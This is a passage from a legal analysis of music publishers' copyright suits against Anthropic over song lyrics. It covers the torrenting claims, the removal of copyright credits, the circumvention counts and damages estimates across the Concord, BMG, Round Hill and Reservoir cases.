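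The publishers asked to add piracy claims late in the case, when the two sides had only until 21 October to finish gathering evidence. The original deadline had been in April. Anthropic accused the publishers of trying to "fundamentally transform this case at the eleventh hour", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Piracy claims can't be added to music publishers' copyright case against Anthropic*, and said they could have uncovered the torrenting through ordinary discovery. The publishers said Anthropic had concealed it.

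Lee refused the request on 8 October because, she said at the hearing, the publishers had not been diligent in investigating the downloads, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II. Judge Lee rejects Concord Music's request to amend complaint* (2025).

Another judge might have let the publishers amend their complaint. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria allowed authors to add a claim about BitTorrent uploads when their suit was almost three years old and they had already filed four versions of the complaint. He called the decision "quite difficult" in his *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint*.

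Lee's refusal raised the question of whether the publishers could sue over the torrenting at all. *Does Concord Music now face claim preclusion on Anthropic's alleged bittorrenting* (2025), on the same blog, discusses that question. Claim preclusion stops people from suing again over something they raised, or could have raised, in a case that ended in a final judgment. *Concord I* has not ended, but courts apply a similar rule to plaintiffs who split one claim between two open cases. In *Adams v. California Department of Health Services* (2007), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a second suit by a plaintiff who had tried too late to add the same claims to the first.

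Anthropic would have trouble using that rule here. The publishers say Anthropic opposed the amendment by arguing that the torrenting had nothing to do with *Concord I*. It would now have to argue that the publishers should have brought both sets of claims together.

The statute of limitations is a more obvious defence, because Anthropic's downloads in June 2021 and July 2022 were both more than three years before the publishers filed *Concord II*. The publishers answer that they discovered the torrenting only in 2025. Their claim is late only if they knew, or should have known, about the downloads before 28 January 2023. They had no right to demand Anthropic's documents until they sued it in October 2023, so Lee's criticism of their diligence weakens their answer less than it might seem.

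### The songs and the songbooks

The publishers attached two lists of songs to their original complaint. The first has 714 songs that they say were in the torrented books, including "Wild Horses", "Sweet Caroline" and "Radioactive". The second has 20,517 songs that they say Anthropic copied to train newer versions of Claude, which then reproduced them. *Concord I* covers older models, and the second suit covers those released since the publishers first amended their complaint in that case, including the Claude 4.5 models from autumn 2025.

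The publishers said in a statement that damages could exceed $3 billion, according to Engadget's *Music publishers sue Anthropic for $3 billion over 'flagrant piracy'*. The figure matches the maximum award for wilful infringement, $150,000 a song, which comes to about $3.08 billion for the 20,517 songs on the longer list. At the ordinary minimum of $750 a song, the total would be about $15.4 million.

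Engadget also conflated the two lists when it wrote that the publishers accuse Anthropic of illegally downloading more than 20,000 songs. The torrenting list would bring at most $107.1 million, though the publishers say the list is incomplete. Most of the $3 billion therefore depends on the claims about training and outputs, and on the same fair use dispute as *Concord I*.

The publishers worked out which songbooks Anthropic had taken by using non-confidential catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs that Anthropic had downloaded along with the books. The publishers say they found many hundreds of relevant books, including *The Best Songs Ever*, a *Harry Styles Songbook* and a guitar edition of the Rolling Stones album *Let It Bleed*. Many came from Hal Leonard and Alfred Music, which pay the publishers for the right to print their songs.

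This is more specific than anything Reservoir is reported to have alleged about books. A catalogue entry doesn't prove that Anthropic downloaded a particular file, but discovery could quickly show whether it did if the company still has the files.

The publishers also object to Anthropic's scanning of print books it bought, which they say included at least hundreds of songbooks. Alsup held in *Bartz* that such scanning was fair use. The publishers contrast it with Google's book-scanning project, which gave the public a search tool, and say Anthropic kept the text for its own purposes. But Alsup did not rely on public benefit when he approved the scanning, so the publishers would need Lee to take a different view.

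### How BitTorrent uploads while it downloads

On an ordinary website, a user downloads a file from the site's server and sends nothing back. BitTorrent divides the file into small pieces, which users send to each other.

If a songbook file is split into 100 pieces, the downloader's software finds other people who have some or all of them and requests different pieces from each person. Once it has a piece, it can offer that piece to anyone who still needs it, so the downloader may be sending out piece 10 while waiting for piece 50. The people exchanging pieces are called a swarm.

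Copyright owners have the exclusive right to reproduce their work and to distribute copies of it. The publishers say Anthropic violated the reproduction right by downloading and the distribution right by uploading.

The publishers infer the uploading from how BitTorrent normally works. That is a reasonable basis for an allegation, but some BitTorrent programs let users restrict uploads, and the Ninth Circuit has held that distribution requires the "actual dissemination" of a copy. They will probably need Anthropic's settings, logs or testimony to prove that it uploaded anything.

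They also allege that each work Anthropic torrented was probably shared thousands or even tens of thousands of times. That may be true of a whole swarm, but it is unlikely to be true of Anthropic's own uploads. Every piece that one person downloads, someone else has uploaded. If ten people each download a 50-megabyte songbook, the swarm has uploaded 500 megabytes in total, an average of no more than one copy per downloader. Anthropic could have uploaded more than the average, but to share one book a thousand times, it would have had to upload a thousand times the book's size.

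### Why the publishers plead torrenting separately

If Lee rules that training on lyrics is fair use, the publishers could lose most of their case over training. They want the torrenting claim to survive such a ruling, so they call each download a "standalone act" of infringement that later training could not excuse. Alsup's refusal to treat Anthropic's pirated library as fair use supports this argument.

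Anthropic's account of its training data also helps them. Anthropic denies using any of the LibGen or PiLiMi books to train its commercial Claude models. That is a good answer to a claim that Claude learned lyrics from those books, but the denial also makes the downloads harder to defend as a step towards training. Anthropic could still say that it downloaded the books for research models, or to decide which books to use. Alsup rejected a similar argument in *Bartz*.

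Uploading is even harder to connect with training, because sending a songbook to someone else does nothing to train a model. Anthropic could argue that any uploads were an incidental part of downloading, but that argument would help little if the downloads were not fair use either.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World points out that the separate torrenting claim doesn't multiply the damages, because the publishers can still win only one statutory award per work. For a song on both lists, the claim gives them another way to win that award. It may also help them show that the infringement was wilful, because they cite evidence that Anthropic knew the libraries were illegal.

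### The claims against Amodei and Mann

The publishers also personally sued two of Anthropic's founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and Ben Mann. They must connect each man to the copying, since a company's officers aren't liable for its infringement just because of their positions.

Mann downloaded the LibGen books himself. The publishers allege that he first discussed the download with Amodei, chief science officer Jared Kaplan and other senior staff. They say that Anthropic's archive team had called LibGen a "blatant violation of copyright" and Amodei had described it as "sketchy", but that Amodei and others approved the download anyway. For much of this they cite Mann's sworn testimony in *Bartz*.

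The plaintiffs say Amodei and Mann also took part in the decision to torrent from PiLiMi in 2022. Anthropic's engineers first compared that library with the LibGen books they already had, then downloaded only the roughly two million that were missing. If proved, this would make it hard for the company to claim that it took the books carelessly, without knowing what was in the collection.

The publishers accuse Amodei of direct infringement by torrenting and of contributory infringement, meaning that he helped or encouraged others to do it. The distinction matters more since the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in favour of the internet provider Cox and narrowed liability for other people's infringement. After that ruling, the publishers dropped their vicarious infringement claim and filed an amended complaint, according to the website AI Musicpreneur. They kept the contributory claim over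 torrenting against the two founders.

When several defendants are jointly responsible for infringing a work, the owner gets a single award of statutory damages and can collect it from any of them, so suing the founders does not triple the damages. The claims against them could still put pressure on Anthropic to settle, since its chief executive has a personal stake in the result.

### The August 2026 motions

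On 3 August, Anthropic and Amodei filed separate motions to dismiss parts of the publishers' second amended complaint. Anthropic challenged two claims, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026).

Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss the claim that Claude reproduces lyrics in its answers. It said the publishers had accused it of infringing thousands of songs without giving "even a single example of any allegedly infringing output". It argued that the dismissal should be permanent because they had already had years, and several complaints, in which to find one.

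The objection is partly fair, because the publishers could have asked Claude for a lyric and saved the answer without needing Anthropic's internal records. But the lack of an example doesn't show that the newer models never reproduce the publishers' songs, and the publishers had produced outputs for all 499 songs in *Concord I*. Lee would have to decide whether evidence about older models made the same allegation plausible for newer ones.

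Anthropic also challenged the claim that it removed copyright management information (CMI). It argued that the law applies only when someone removes CMI from a complete work, in this case a whole composition with both words and music. Anthropic said the publishers had never alleged that it possessed whole compositions.

That is hard to reconcile with the original complaint, which alleges that Anthropic downloaded books of sheet music and lyrics containing the publishers' compositions. But the publishers say Anthropic removed the CMI during training, and Anthropic denies training its commercial models on the LibGen and PiLiMi books. To use those songbooks for this claim, the publishers would need evidence that Anthropic's denial is wrong or that it removed CMI from the books for some other purpose.

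Amodei asked Lee to dismiss only the direct infringement claim against him, not the contributory one, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). His lawyers said the publishers had alleged "zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself", and that their allegations amounted at most to contributory infringement.

In oppositions filed on 31 August, the publishers argued that a chief executive who authorises or directs copying is directly liable for it, and that Amodei had directed employees to torrent from both libraries. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* reports that they called the challenges to their case "thin" and accused Anthropic of mischaracterising the law.

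The Ninth Circuit has long held that corporate officers can be personally liable for wrongs they authorise or direct. It is less clear that giving an order makes someone the direct infringer. Amodei's argument resembles Anthropic's position on Claude's outputs in *Concord I*, where the company says the direct infringer is whoever causes the copying. On that view, Mann copied the LibGen books and Amodei, at most, helped or encouraged him.

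### What the judge dismissed on 4 November

Lee was due to hear both motions on 4 November. That day a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend. Law360 described these as claims that the defendants "ripped off lyrics from over 20,000 songs", which could suggest that the whole suit had failed.

The ruling was almost certainly narrower, because neither defendant had asked for the whole suit to end. The motions show which claims were at risk. Amodei challenged only one claim, so that is presumably the one he beat. Anthropic challenged two, and Law360's headline refers to "lyric infringement claims", which fits the output claim better than the CMI claim. The last column of this table is inferred from the motions and that report:

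| Claim | Defendant | Challenged in August? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement by torrenting | Anthropic and Mann | No | Continues |
| Direct infringement by torrenting | Amodei | Yes | Dismissed for now |
| Contributory infringement by torrenting | Amodei and Mann | No | Continues |
| Copying for training | Anthropic | No | Continues |
| Lyrics in Claude's outputs | Anthropic | Yes | Probably dismissed for now |
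| Removal of CMI | Anthropic | Yes | Unclear |

The judge's reasons must also be inferred. If she accepted the defendants' arguments, the output claim failed because the publishers gave no example, and the direct claim against Amodei failed because they had not alleged that he did any copying himself.

Anthropic's win would then be limited. The publishers can still seek the same maximum damages for infringement, because the training claim covers the same 20,517 songs. Amodei would remain a defendant on the contributory claim. The judge also let the publishers try again on the output claim, which Anthropic had asked to have permanently dismissed.

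The publishers could repair that claim by adding examples of newer Claude models reproducing their songs. The direct claim against Amodei would be harder to repair if the judge decided that authorising a download is not direct infringement, because more detail about his approval would not help. It is unclear whether the publishers have filed a new complaint since the ruling.

### How much of this applies to Reservoir

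Reservoir cites Anthropic's torrenting, but it reportedly sues only the company and pleads only three counts: infringement, circumvention and removal of copyright management information. The reasons for dismissing the claim against Amodei therefore do not apply to its case. The ruling also does not affect Reservoir's circumvention count, because the *Concord II* publishers did not plead one.

Anthropic's objection in *Concord II* about missing examples could matter more. Reservoir alleges that a recent Claude model reproduces songs when a user asks for a remake. Anthropic can make the same objection again unless Reservoir's complaint includes an example of Claude doing this with one of Reservoir's own songs.

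A few examples might not be enough for every model. In a similar suit by BMG, Anthropic has asked Lee to dismiss the output claim for newer Claude models, according to PayAuthors' *Asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), and a hearing is set for 24 February 2027. Reservoir would be safest with examples from each generation of Claude it wants to include. Even if Reservoir lost the output part of its infringement count, the training part could continue.

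Anthropic's argument about complete works would apply almost unchanged to Reservoir's CMI count, because Reservoir owns or controls whole compositions but accuses Anthropic of copying their lyrics. If the judge accepted that argument on 4 November, Reservoir should expect to face it too.

The larger difference is that Reservoir has no separate torrenting count. Its infringement count might be broad enough to cover pirated downloads, because a plaintiff can include several acts of copying in one count. But Reservoir would need to allege that the downloads contained its songs, and a general reference to the conduct at issue in *Bartz* would not establish that. Without such an allegation, a ruling that training is fair use would hurt Reservoir's case far more than it would hurt *Concord II*.

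Reservoir could fix this fairly easily by searching the LibGen and PiLiMi catalogues for songbooks that contain any of its 853 songs. Federal rules let it amend its complaint once without permission, up to 21 days after Anthropic responds. After that, it would need Anthropic's consent or the judge's permission. The Concord publishers asked for the judge's permission late in their first case and did not get it.

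## The counts on removed credits and bypassed protections

Even if Judge Lee rules that training on lyrics is fair use, Reservoir's two DMCA counts might survive, because courts have not settled whether fair use is a defence to either. Without a finding of wilful infringement, the separate damages for these counts would make up nearly half of the calculated maximum.

### Removing a credit under section 1202

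Section 1202 protects copyright management information (CMI) when it is "conveyed in connection with" a copy of the work. CMI includes titles, names, copyright notices and the terms for using a work. The section bars anyone from intentionally removing or altering CMI without permission, and from distributing copies of a work knowing that someone has removed the CMI.

The defendant must also have known, or had reason to know, that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. Reservoir would have to prove both that Anthropic meant to remove the credits and that it had reason to know this would help someone infringe or conceal an infringement, a double requirement lawyers call "double scienter".

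On the invented lyrics page for "Paper Lanterns", the title, the credit to Dana Wells and the footer, "© 2004 Harbour Lane Music", are all CMI for the song. A footer that named only the website would be much less useful to a publisher, because it would not identify the song's owner.

An extraction program might save the lyric but drop Wells's name. The removal was probably not intentional if the developer never noticed that the program discarded names, but if the developer tested the program, saw the names disappear and chose it for that reason, intent is easy to prove.

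It is harder to show that the developer had reason to expect infringement as a result. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), two photographers sued a company whose property-listing software could lose details embedded in their photographs, including the photographers' names. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because they had not shown that the company knew, or should have known, that this would lead to infringement, and a general possibility of infringement was not enough.

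Reservoir's best argument is probably that deleting copyright notices from the lyrics helped conceal their use in training. A model trained on thousands of lyrics with the notices attached might print one whenever it reproduced a song, which would reveal that its developer had used copyrighted text.

Anthropic can offer the more ordinary explanation that footers and menus make poor training text. Round Hill's allegation that Anthropic considered ownership details "useless junk" supports both sides. It suggests that Anthropic removed them deliberately, but also that it did so to discard useless text rather than to hide something.

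### Does fair use excuse the removal?

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors made the concealment argument about Meta's Llama models. Judge Chhabria rejected their claim two days after ruling that Meta's training was fair use. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he reasoned that removing CMI is unlawful only if it helps infringement, and that fair use is by definition not infringement. He also doubted that Congress would excuse someone for copying a work but punish them for dropping "some boilerplate" from it.

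A New Jersey judge had reached the opposite conclusion in *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group* (2015), after a radio station posted a magazine photograph without the photographer's credit. The judge thought a CMI claim could succeed even if the copying was fair use, partly because section 1202 does not expressly require an infringement to result. Chhabria was not persuaded, and neither decision binds Lee. Chhabria's fits the statute better, because the statute requires a link to "an infringement".

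His reasoning still leaves Reservoir an argument. If Lee decided that training was fair use but that Claude infringed when it recited whole songs, Reservoir could argue that removing the credits helped to conceal those infringing answers. Reservoir would need to show that Anthropic had reason to expect such answers when it cleaned the data.

### *Doe v. GitHub*

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest site for storing and sharing open-source software. Programmers who publish code there often let others reuse it on condition that copies keep the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence. GitHub and OpenAI built Copilot, a tool that writes code using a language model trained on billions of lines of public code.

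A group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. They alleged that Copilot removed CMI by sometimes reproducing their code "essentially verbatim" without the notices. They did not claim copyright infringement, so their copyright case depended entirely on section 1202 (EFF, 2025). Reservoir has pleaded both infringement and violations of section 1202.

In *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, District Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the programmers' CMI claim twice. The second time, he held that section 1202 covers only identical copies and that the programmers had not plausibly alleged any, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). In September 2024 he certified the issue for immediate appeal (Venable, *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

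The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* on 16 September 2026. Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote that Copilot did not "remove or alter" copyright management information from a copy of an existing protected work. By the programmers' own account, it created new works that had never contained that information.

The programmers lost because they had not alleged that anyone removed copyright management information (CMI). CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes the opinion's warning against "merely alleging that a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI". Although CCIA, a technology trade group, had filed a brief supporting GitHub's side, it acknowledges that similarity between two works can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the CMI.

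EFF had also filed a brief in the case. In the group's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) called the decision a big win for internet users and programmers. But the panel left open an important question, the programmers' "input" theory about the removal of notices at the training stage. The judges declined to consider it because the programmers had not properly raised it earlier, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*.

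### Anthropic's use of the ruling

The publishers in *Concord I* brought their CMI claim against Anthropic before the GitHub ruling. Lee dismissed it in March 2025 with permission to amend, and the publishers filed a new complaint that April (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The new complaint described the test of extraction programs in which Anthropic allegedly preferred the one that deleted a copyright notice. According to Loeb & Loeb, Anthropic argued that the publishers still had not adequately alleged that it knew the removal would help conceal infringement. Lee let the claim go ahead in October 2025.

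Anthropic later asked for summary judgment on it. The day after the GitHub ruling, the company told Lee that the decision was relevant to its DMCA arguments and offered to file a short brief about it, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

Anthropic set out its position more fully in an October motion against BMG. PayAuthors reports three arguments: that Claude's outputs are new works from which nobody removed any CMI, that BMG had not plausibly alleged removal during training, and that BMG had not met the double scienter requirement. Only the first comes directly from the GitHub ruling.

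The *Concord I* publishers filed their last main brief in August, a month before that ruling, but their complaint already contains an answer to it. They accuse Anthropic of choosing software that deleted notices from text it had collected, which is removal from an existing copy. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether such removal is lawful.

The publishers' response is weaker for Claude's outputs. A lyric that Claude recites without the songwriter's name is much like code that Copilot writes without its licence. If Lee treats the two alike, a missing credit in an output will not prove that the credit was removed, even when every word of the song matches.

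### Reservoir's theory about the training copy

The GitHub panel declined to consider input theories like Reservoir's allegation about extraction tools, so its ruling neither defeats nor supports Reservoir's claim. Reservoir must still prove that credits were removed.

The two sides could disagree about whether extraction removes the credits. The original page may stay on disk with its credits intact, and only the new file lacks them. Anthropic could say that the new file never contained the credits, much as Miller said of Copilot's code.

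Reservoir can reply with good reason that the new file is a copy of the same lyric, not a new work. Someone who photocopies a poem with the poet's name covered has removed the name from that copy, even though the book is unharmed. In an earlier appeal in *Murphy*, a federal appeals court in 2011 let the photographer pursue his CMI claim after the station had cropped out his credit.

*Beyond Infringement*, a student note in the *Stanford Law Review* (Bersh 2026), describes section 1202 as requiring people who copy a work to copy its CMI too. On that reading, Reservoir would need to show only that the credit was missing from the new file. The Ninth Circuit requires removal, which makes that reading harder to defend, at least for works generated by a model.

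Other courts have reached mixed results on CMI claims against AI developers. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of New York accepted in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* that a claim of intentional CMI removal could survive a motion to dismiss, according to Barry Sookman's blog (2025). In August 2026, a California judge dismissed an artist's claim that Meta had removed CMI from art used for training, but let the artist try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

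Another New York judge, Colleen McMahon, dismissed a similar suit by the news site Raw Story in 2024. She held that removing CMI from training data had not by itself caused the publisher a concrete injury. Reservoir can point to Claude's alleged recitations as its injury, so the outputs can support the CMI count even if they don't count as removals of CMI.

The most useful evidence would be a saved lyrics page with its credits, alongside the cleaned file Anthropic made from it. Even with that evidence, Reservoir may have to overcome Anthropic's argument from *Concord II* that the law covers only complete compositions. It is unclear whether a judge accepted that argument on 4 November.

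### Access controls and copy controls

For the circumvention count, Reservoir must show that Anthropic circumvented a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does this if people ordinarily have to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Circumvention includes decrypting the work and avoiding, bypassing or disabling the measure.

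Section 1201 treats controls on access differently from controls on copying. A paywall that hides a lyric from non-subscribers controls access, and section 1201 bars people from bypassing it. A page that shows everyone the words but disables copy and paste controls only copying. Section 1201 bars supplying tools designed to defeat that restriction, but it does not bar getting round it. The resulting copy may still infringe copyright.

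Judge Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, drew three principles from earlier cases:

- A measure can control access even if many people are allowed through. In *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had circumvented DVD encryption by using unauthorised software, although anyone could watch the discs on a licensed player.
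- A measure does not count if another route to the work is wide open. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule to the game *World of Warcraft* in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010).
- A person who enters through the authorised process without permission has not circumvented it. In a 2004 case, a New York judge held that using a password issued to someone else was not circumvention.

In *MDY*, the Ninth Circuit also held that a copyright owner can win a claim over access controls without linking the circumvention to any infringement. It left open whether fair use could be a defence to such a claim. Lee could therefore find that training on lyrics was fair use and still hold Anthropic liable for circumventing access controls to get them.

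### Recent rulings on stream-ripping

By May 2026, plaintiffs had filed more than twenty lawsuits under section 1201 over the scraping of YouTube videos and other web data, according to an overview from the legal directory Chambers. Many concern YouTube's "rolling cipher". Each video has a visible address for its page and a hidden address for its media file. YouTube encrypts the hidden address with a method that changes periodically. Programs such as YT-DLP find the file anyway and save it.

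Saylor considered the cipher in the record labels' Massachusetts case against Suno. After Suno disclosed in May 2025, in answer to the labels' written questions, that it had downloaded audio from YouTube, the labels asked to add a circumvention claim. Suno objected that anyone can stream the songs for free, so the cipher only prevents copying.

On 18 August 2026 Saylor allowed the new claim. He reasoned that free access does not rule out an access control, because YouTube may still require everyone to go through its player. He wrote that, by Suno's logic, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a player with each disc. But he said that nobody had yet established how the cipher or the downloading programs worked. A program might decipher the address with a key that YouTube had issued, which might not be circumvention.

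Judge Hellerstein had taken a similar approach in April in the labels' New York case against Udio, another music generator. In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), he found the circumvention claim plausible and put off deciding the cipher's legal status until the parties had produced more evidence.

The closest ruling to Reservoir's case is *Cordova v. Huneault*, from January 2026, because it comes from the same federal court. Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi held that a YouTube creator had adequately alleged that the cipher controlled access to his videos (quoted in Copyhype, 2026). A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law* (2026), criticises her for treating publicly viewable videos as locked. The criticism has some force, since many people would say they already have access to a video they can watch, but the DVD cases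 make her view hard to dismiss.

Defendants are still disputing this point in California. Apple argues that YouTube creators are suing it under the wrong part of the DMCA, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*. In a proposed class action against OpenAI in the same court as Reservoir's case, *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) describes YouTube as a "controlled streaming environment".

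### Captions and lyrics pages

These rulings are less helpful against Anthropic, because Reservoir says lyrics reached Claude through YouTube captions, not audio. The labels say the cipher protects the file that contains a video's picture and sound, but captions are separate text. Proof News reported in 2024 that the script behind The Pile's caption collection fetched them the same way a viewer's browser does. If so, Reservoir would have to identify some other protection that the script got past.

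Lyrics sites present a similar problem, since many show the words to anyone who opens the page. The user agreement and privacy policy that Fortune mentions in its coverage of the Sony and Warner Chappell suit are written restrictions, not technical barriers, so violating them might be a breach of contract but would not be circumvention.

It would also not be enough to show that a crawler had ignored a site's robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated visitors should avoid but does not block access to them. In *Ziff Davis*, Stein compared such a file to a "keep off the grass" sign.

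Reservoir would have a stronger claim if a site used a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. A California federal court held in *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) that a CAPTCHA could be an access control. It is less clear whether scrapers circumvent a measure when they keep changing their internet addresses to avoid blocks. Chambers expects defendants to argue that website owners use such blocks to keep out all bots, not to protect copyrighted works in particular.

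Anthropic might also argue that a lock on one lyrics site is ineffective if another site shows the same song openly. That would stretch the *MDY* rule, which concerned another way into the same copy of a game. If courts accepted this argument, a publisher could lose protection on a paid site because a fan posted the lyrics elsewhere.

### Who did the bypassing?

Reservoir must show that Anthropic itself circumvented the protections, which is difficult if the company downloaded a collection that someone else had already made. Copying a file after someone else has removed its protection may infringe copyright, but it is not circumvention.

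The difficulty is clearest with the captions. EleutherAI gathered them in 2020, before Anthropic existed. The *Concord II* publishers themselves describe The Pile as a third-party dataset, according to PPC Land. An Anthropic spokeswoman told Proof News that YouTube's terms covered direct use of the platform, not use of The Pile. She referred questions about possible breaches to the dataset's creators.

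Most of the other routes raise the same question:

| Alleged or possible route | Who collected the text | Protection that might matter |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube captions in The Pile | EleutherAI | None clearly identified |
| Lyrics pages in Common Crawl | Common Crawl | Usually none on an open page |
| Books3 and the pirate libraries | Earlier uploaders | Encryption on some e-books |
| Lyrics pages crawled by Anthropic | Anthropic | Any CAPTCHA, login or paywall |

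Reservoir could overcome this problem by proving that Anthropic directed someone else to bypass a protection, since a company can be responsible for what its agents do. Choosing to use a finished dataset would be much weaker evidence that Anthropic gave such directions.

Anthropic's own crawler is therefore the most promising basis for this count. If the crawler has always avoided pages that require a login, as the company said in 2025, that would rule out some of the clearest violations. Reservoir can ask Anthropic in discovery how it obtained its training data, as the labels asked Suno. The circumvention count may depend on the answer.

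## The suits by BMG, Round Hill, and Sony with Warner Chappell

Three more groups of music publishers sued Anthropic between the second Concord suit in January 2026 and Reservoir's in October. BMG sued in March, Round Hill on 17 August, and Sony Music Publishing together with Warner Chappell on 28 August. Of the three, only Round Hill pleaded circumvention, as Reservoir later did. The other two suits have separate counts about torrenting.

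### BMG and its 493 songs

BMG, which belongs to the German media group Bertelsmann, owns or controls rights in nearly four million compositions. Its suit of 17 March lists 493 of them, including songs recorded by the Rolling Stones, Bruno Mars and Ariana Grande. Music Business Worldwide's *BMG sues Anthropic for infringement* names "What a Wonderful World", "Kryptonite" and "Uptown Funk" among the 493. Anthropic is the only defendant.

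Before BMG sued, its lawyers sent Anthropic a letter on 24 December 2025 demanding that the company stop, and BMG says it never got an answer. That could help BMG argue that any later copying was wilful, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic believed when it trained its earlier models. A company that thinks it has a fair use defence can also ignore such a letter without admitting anything.

BMG's complaint has five counts. The first covers training, Claude's outputs and the library of books that Anthropic kept, and the second covers torrenting. The third and fourth allege contributory and vicarious liability for infringement by Claude's users, and the fifth alleges that Anthropic removed copyright management information.

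BMG ties some of its songs to particular collections:

| Alleged source | BMG's examples |
|---|---|
| Books3 | "You Can't Always Get What You Want", in a Rolling Stones sheet music anthology; "Beauty and a Beat", in a Justin Bieber songbook |
| YouTube captions in The Pile | "7 Rings" and "Rain on Me" |
| Torrented books | "Rain on Me", "Sympathy for the Devil" and "Grenade" |

BMG also alleges that Anthropic got lyrics from Common Crawl, scraped them from the licensed sites Musixmatch and LyricFind, and scanned printed songbooks. To support its claims about Books3 and the captions, BMG cites search tools that *The Atlantic* and Proof News put online. Any publisher can use the tools to look for its own songs, so Reservoir could easily add similar examples.

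On the CMI count, BMG cites Anthropic's policy of indemnifying customers as evidence of what the company knew. Under the policy, Anthropic promises to protect customers if someone sues over Claude's output. BMG treats this as a sign that Anthropic expected its users to face copyright suits. It also says Anthropic doesn't tell users when an answer contains a lyric stripped of its credits. The policy is weak evidence, because a company might make the same promise to reassure customers about claims it expects to win.

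BMG wants up to $150,000 per work "as part of each distinct infringing activity". It seems to be asking for several awards for one song, such as one for training and another for torrenting. Under the rule of one award per work, the maximum for 493 songs should be $73.95 million. One CMI removal per song could add another $12.3 million. BMG also wants a permanent injunction, a list of its lyrics that Anthropic trained on, and supervised destruction of infringing copies.

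Anthropic did not immediately comment on the suit, according to BusinessWorld's *BMG sues Anthropic for using Bruno Mars, Rolling Stones lyrics*, a version of a Reuters story. The report also wrongly says that Anthropic had settled Universal's lyrics suit for $1.5 billion, which was the amount of the authors' settlement in *Bartz*. The version in Claims Journal (2026) correctly describes Universal's suit as ongoing.

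In October, Anthropic moved to dismiss part of the case, including the claim that its newer models reproduce BMG's lyrics. About a month after BMG pleaded contributory and vicarious infringement, the publishers in *Concord I* moved to drop the same two claims. It is unclear whether BMG still intends to pursue its own.

### Round Hill's billion-dollar figure

Round Hill's suits are the closest model for Reservoir's. Round Hill sued Suno and Anthropic on the same day, with the same lead lawyer, Richard Busch, and alleged infringement, circumvention and removal of copyright management information (CMI). The plaintiffs are Round Hill Music LP and five affiliated funds and holding companies. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill is suing Suno and Anthropic for up to $1B apiece*, they own or control, at least in part, 14,364 compositions and 16,873 recordings.

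The suit against Anthropic lists 500 compositions, among them "Iris", "Total Eclipse of the Heart" and "I Got You (I Feel Good)". Round Hill calls the list a "bellwether", meaning a sample whose outcome would guide how the rest are treated. It plans to add "potentially ten thousand or more" works later. Its estimate of damages, from "hundreds of millions" to perhaps more than $1 billion in each case, depends on adding those works.

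The 500 listed songs would bring at most $75 million for infringement. One act of circumvention and one CMI removal per song would raise that to $88.75 million. This table shows what happens to the infringement award as the list grows:

| Compositions counted | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, as listed | $375,000 | $15 million | $75 million |
| 10,000, as planned | $7.5 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
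| 14,364, the whole catalogue | $10.8 million | $431 million | $2.15 billion |

Round Hill would reach $1 billion with the maximum award on about 6,700 songs, or an average award of $100,000 on 10,000 songs. Either would require a finding of wilful infringement. Without that finding, the highest awards on all three counts for the whole catalogue would total about $826 million.

Round Hill says it will amend its cases against Suno and Anthropic to include recordings. That makes sense against Suno, which trained on audio, but Anthropic allegedly copied only the lyrics, so the recordings are unlikely to close the gap.

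Round Hill could also try to count more than one DMCA violation per song. To reach $1 billion with only the 500 listed songs, it would need about 74 CMI removals per song, at $25,000 each. Round Hill treats each new Claude model as a new act of copying and names four released between 9 June and 24 July 2026, far fewer than the 74 removals needed. This argument is more useful against a defence that Round Hill sued too late, because the latest alleged copying would be only weeks old.

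The right figure for the suit as filed is $75 million. The $1 billion figure is a forecast for a much larger suit, in which Round Hill would have to prove ownership and copying of thousands more songs and persuade a jury to award close to the maximum for most of them.

Round Hill also tries to use Anthropic's own view of copying against it. Around July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was accused of "distilling" Anthropic's Fable model, which means training another model on its answers. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, wrote on X that "illicit, adversarial distillation is IP theft". Round Hill quotes her in its argument against fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide.

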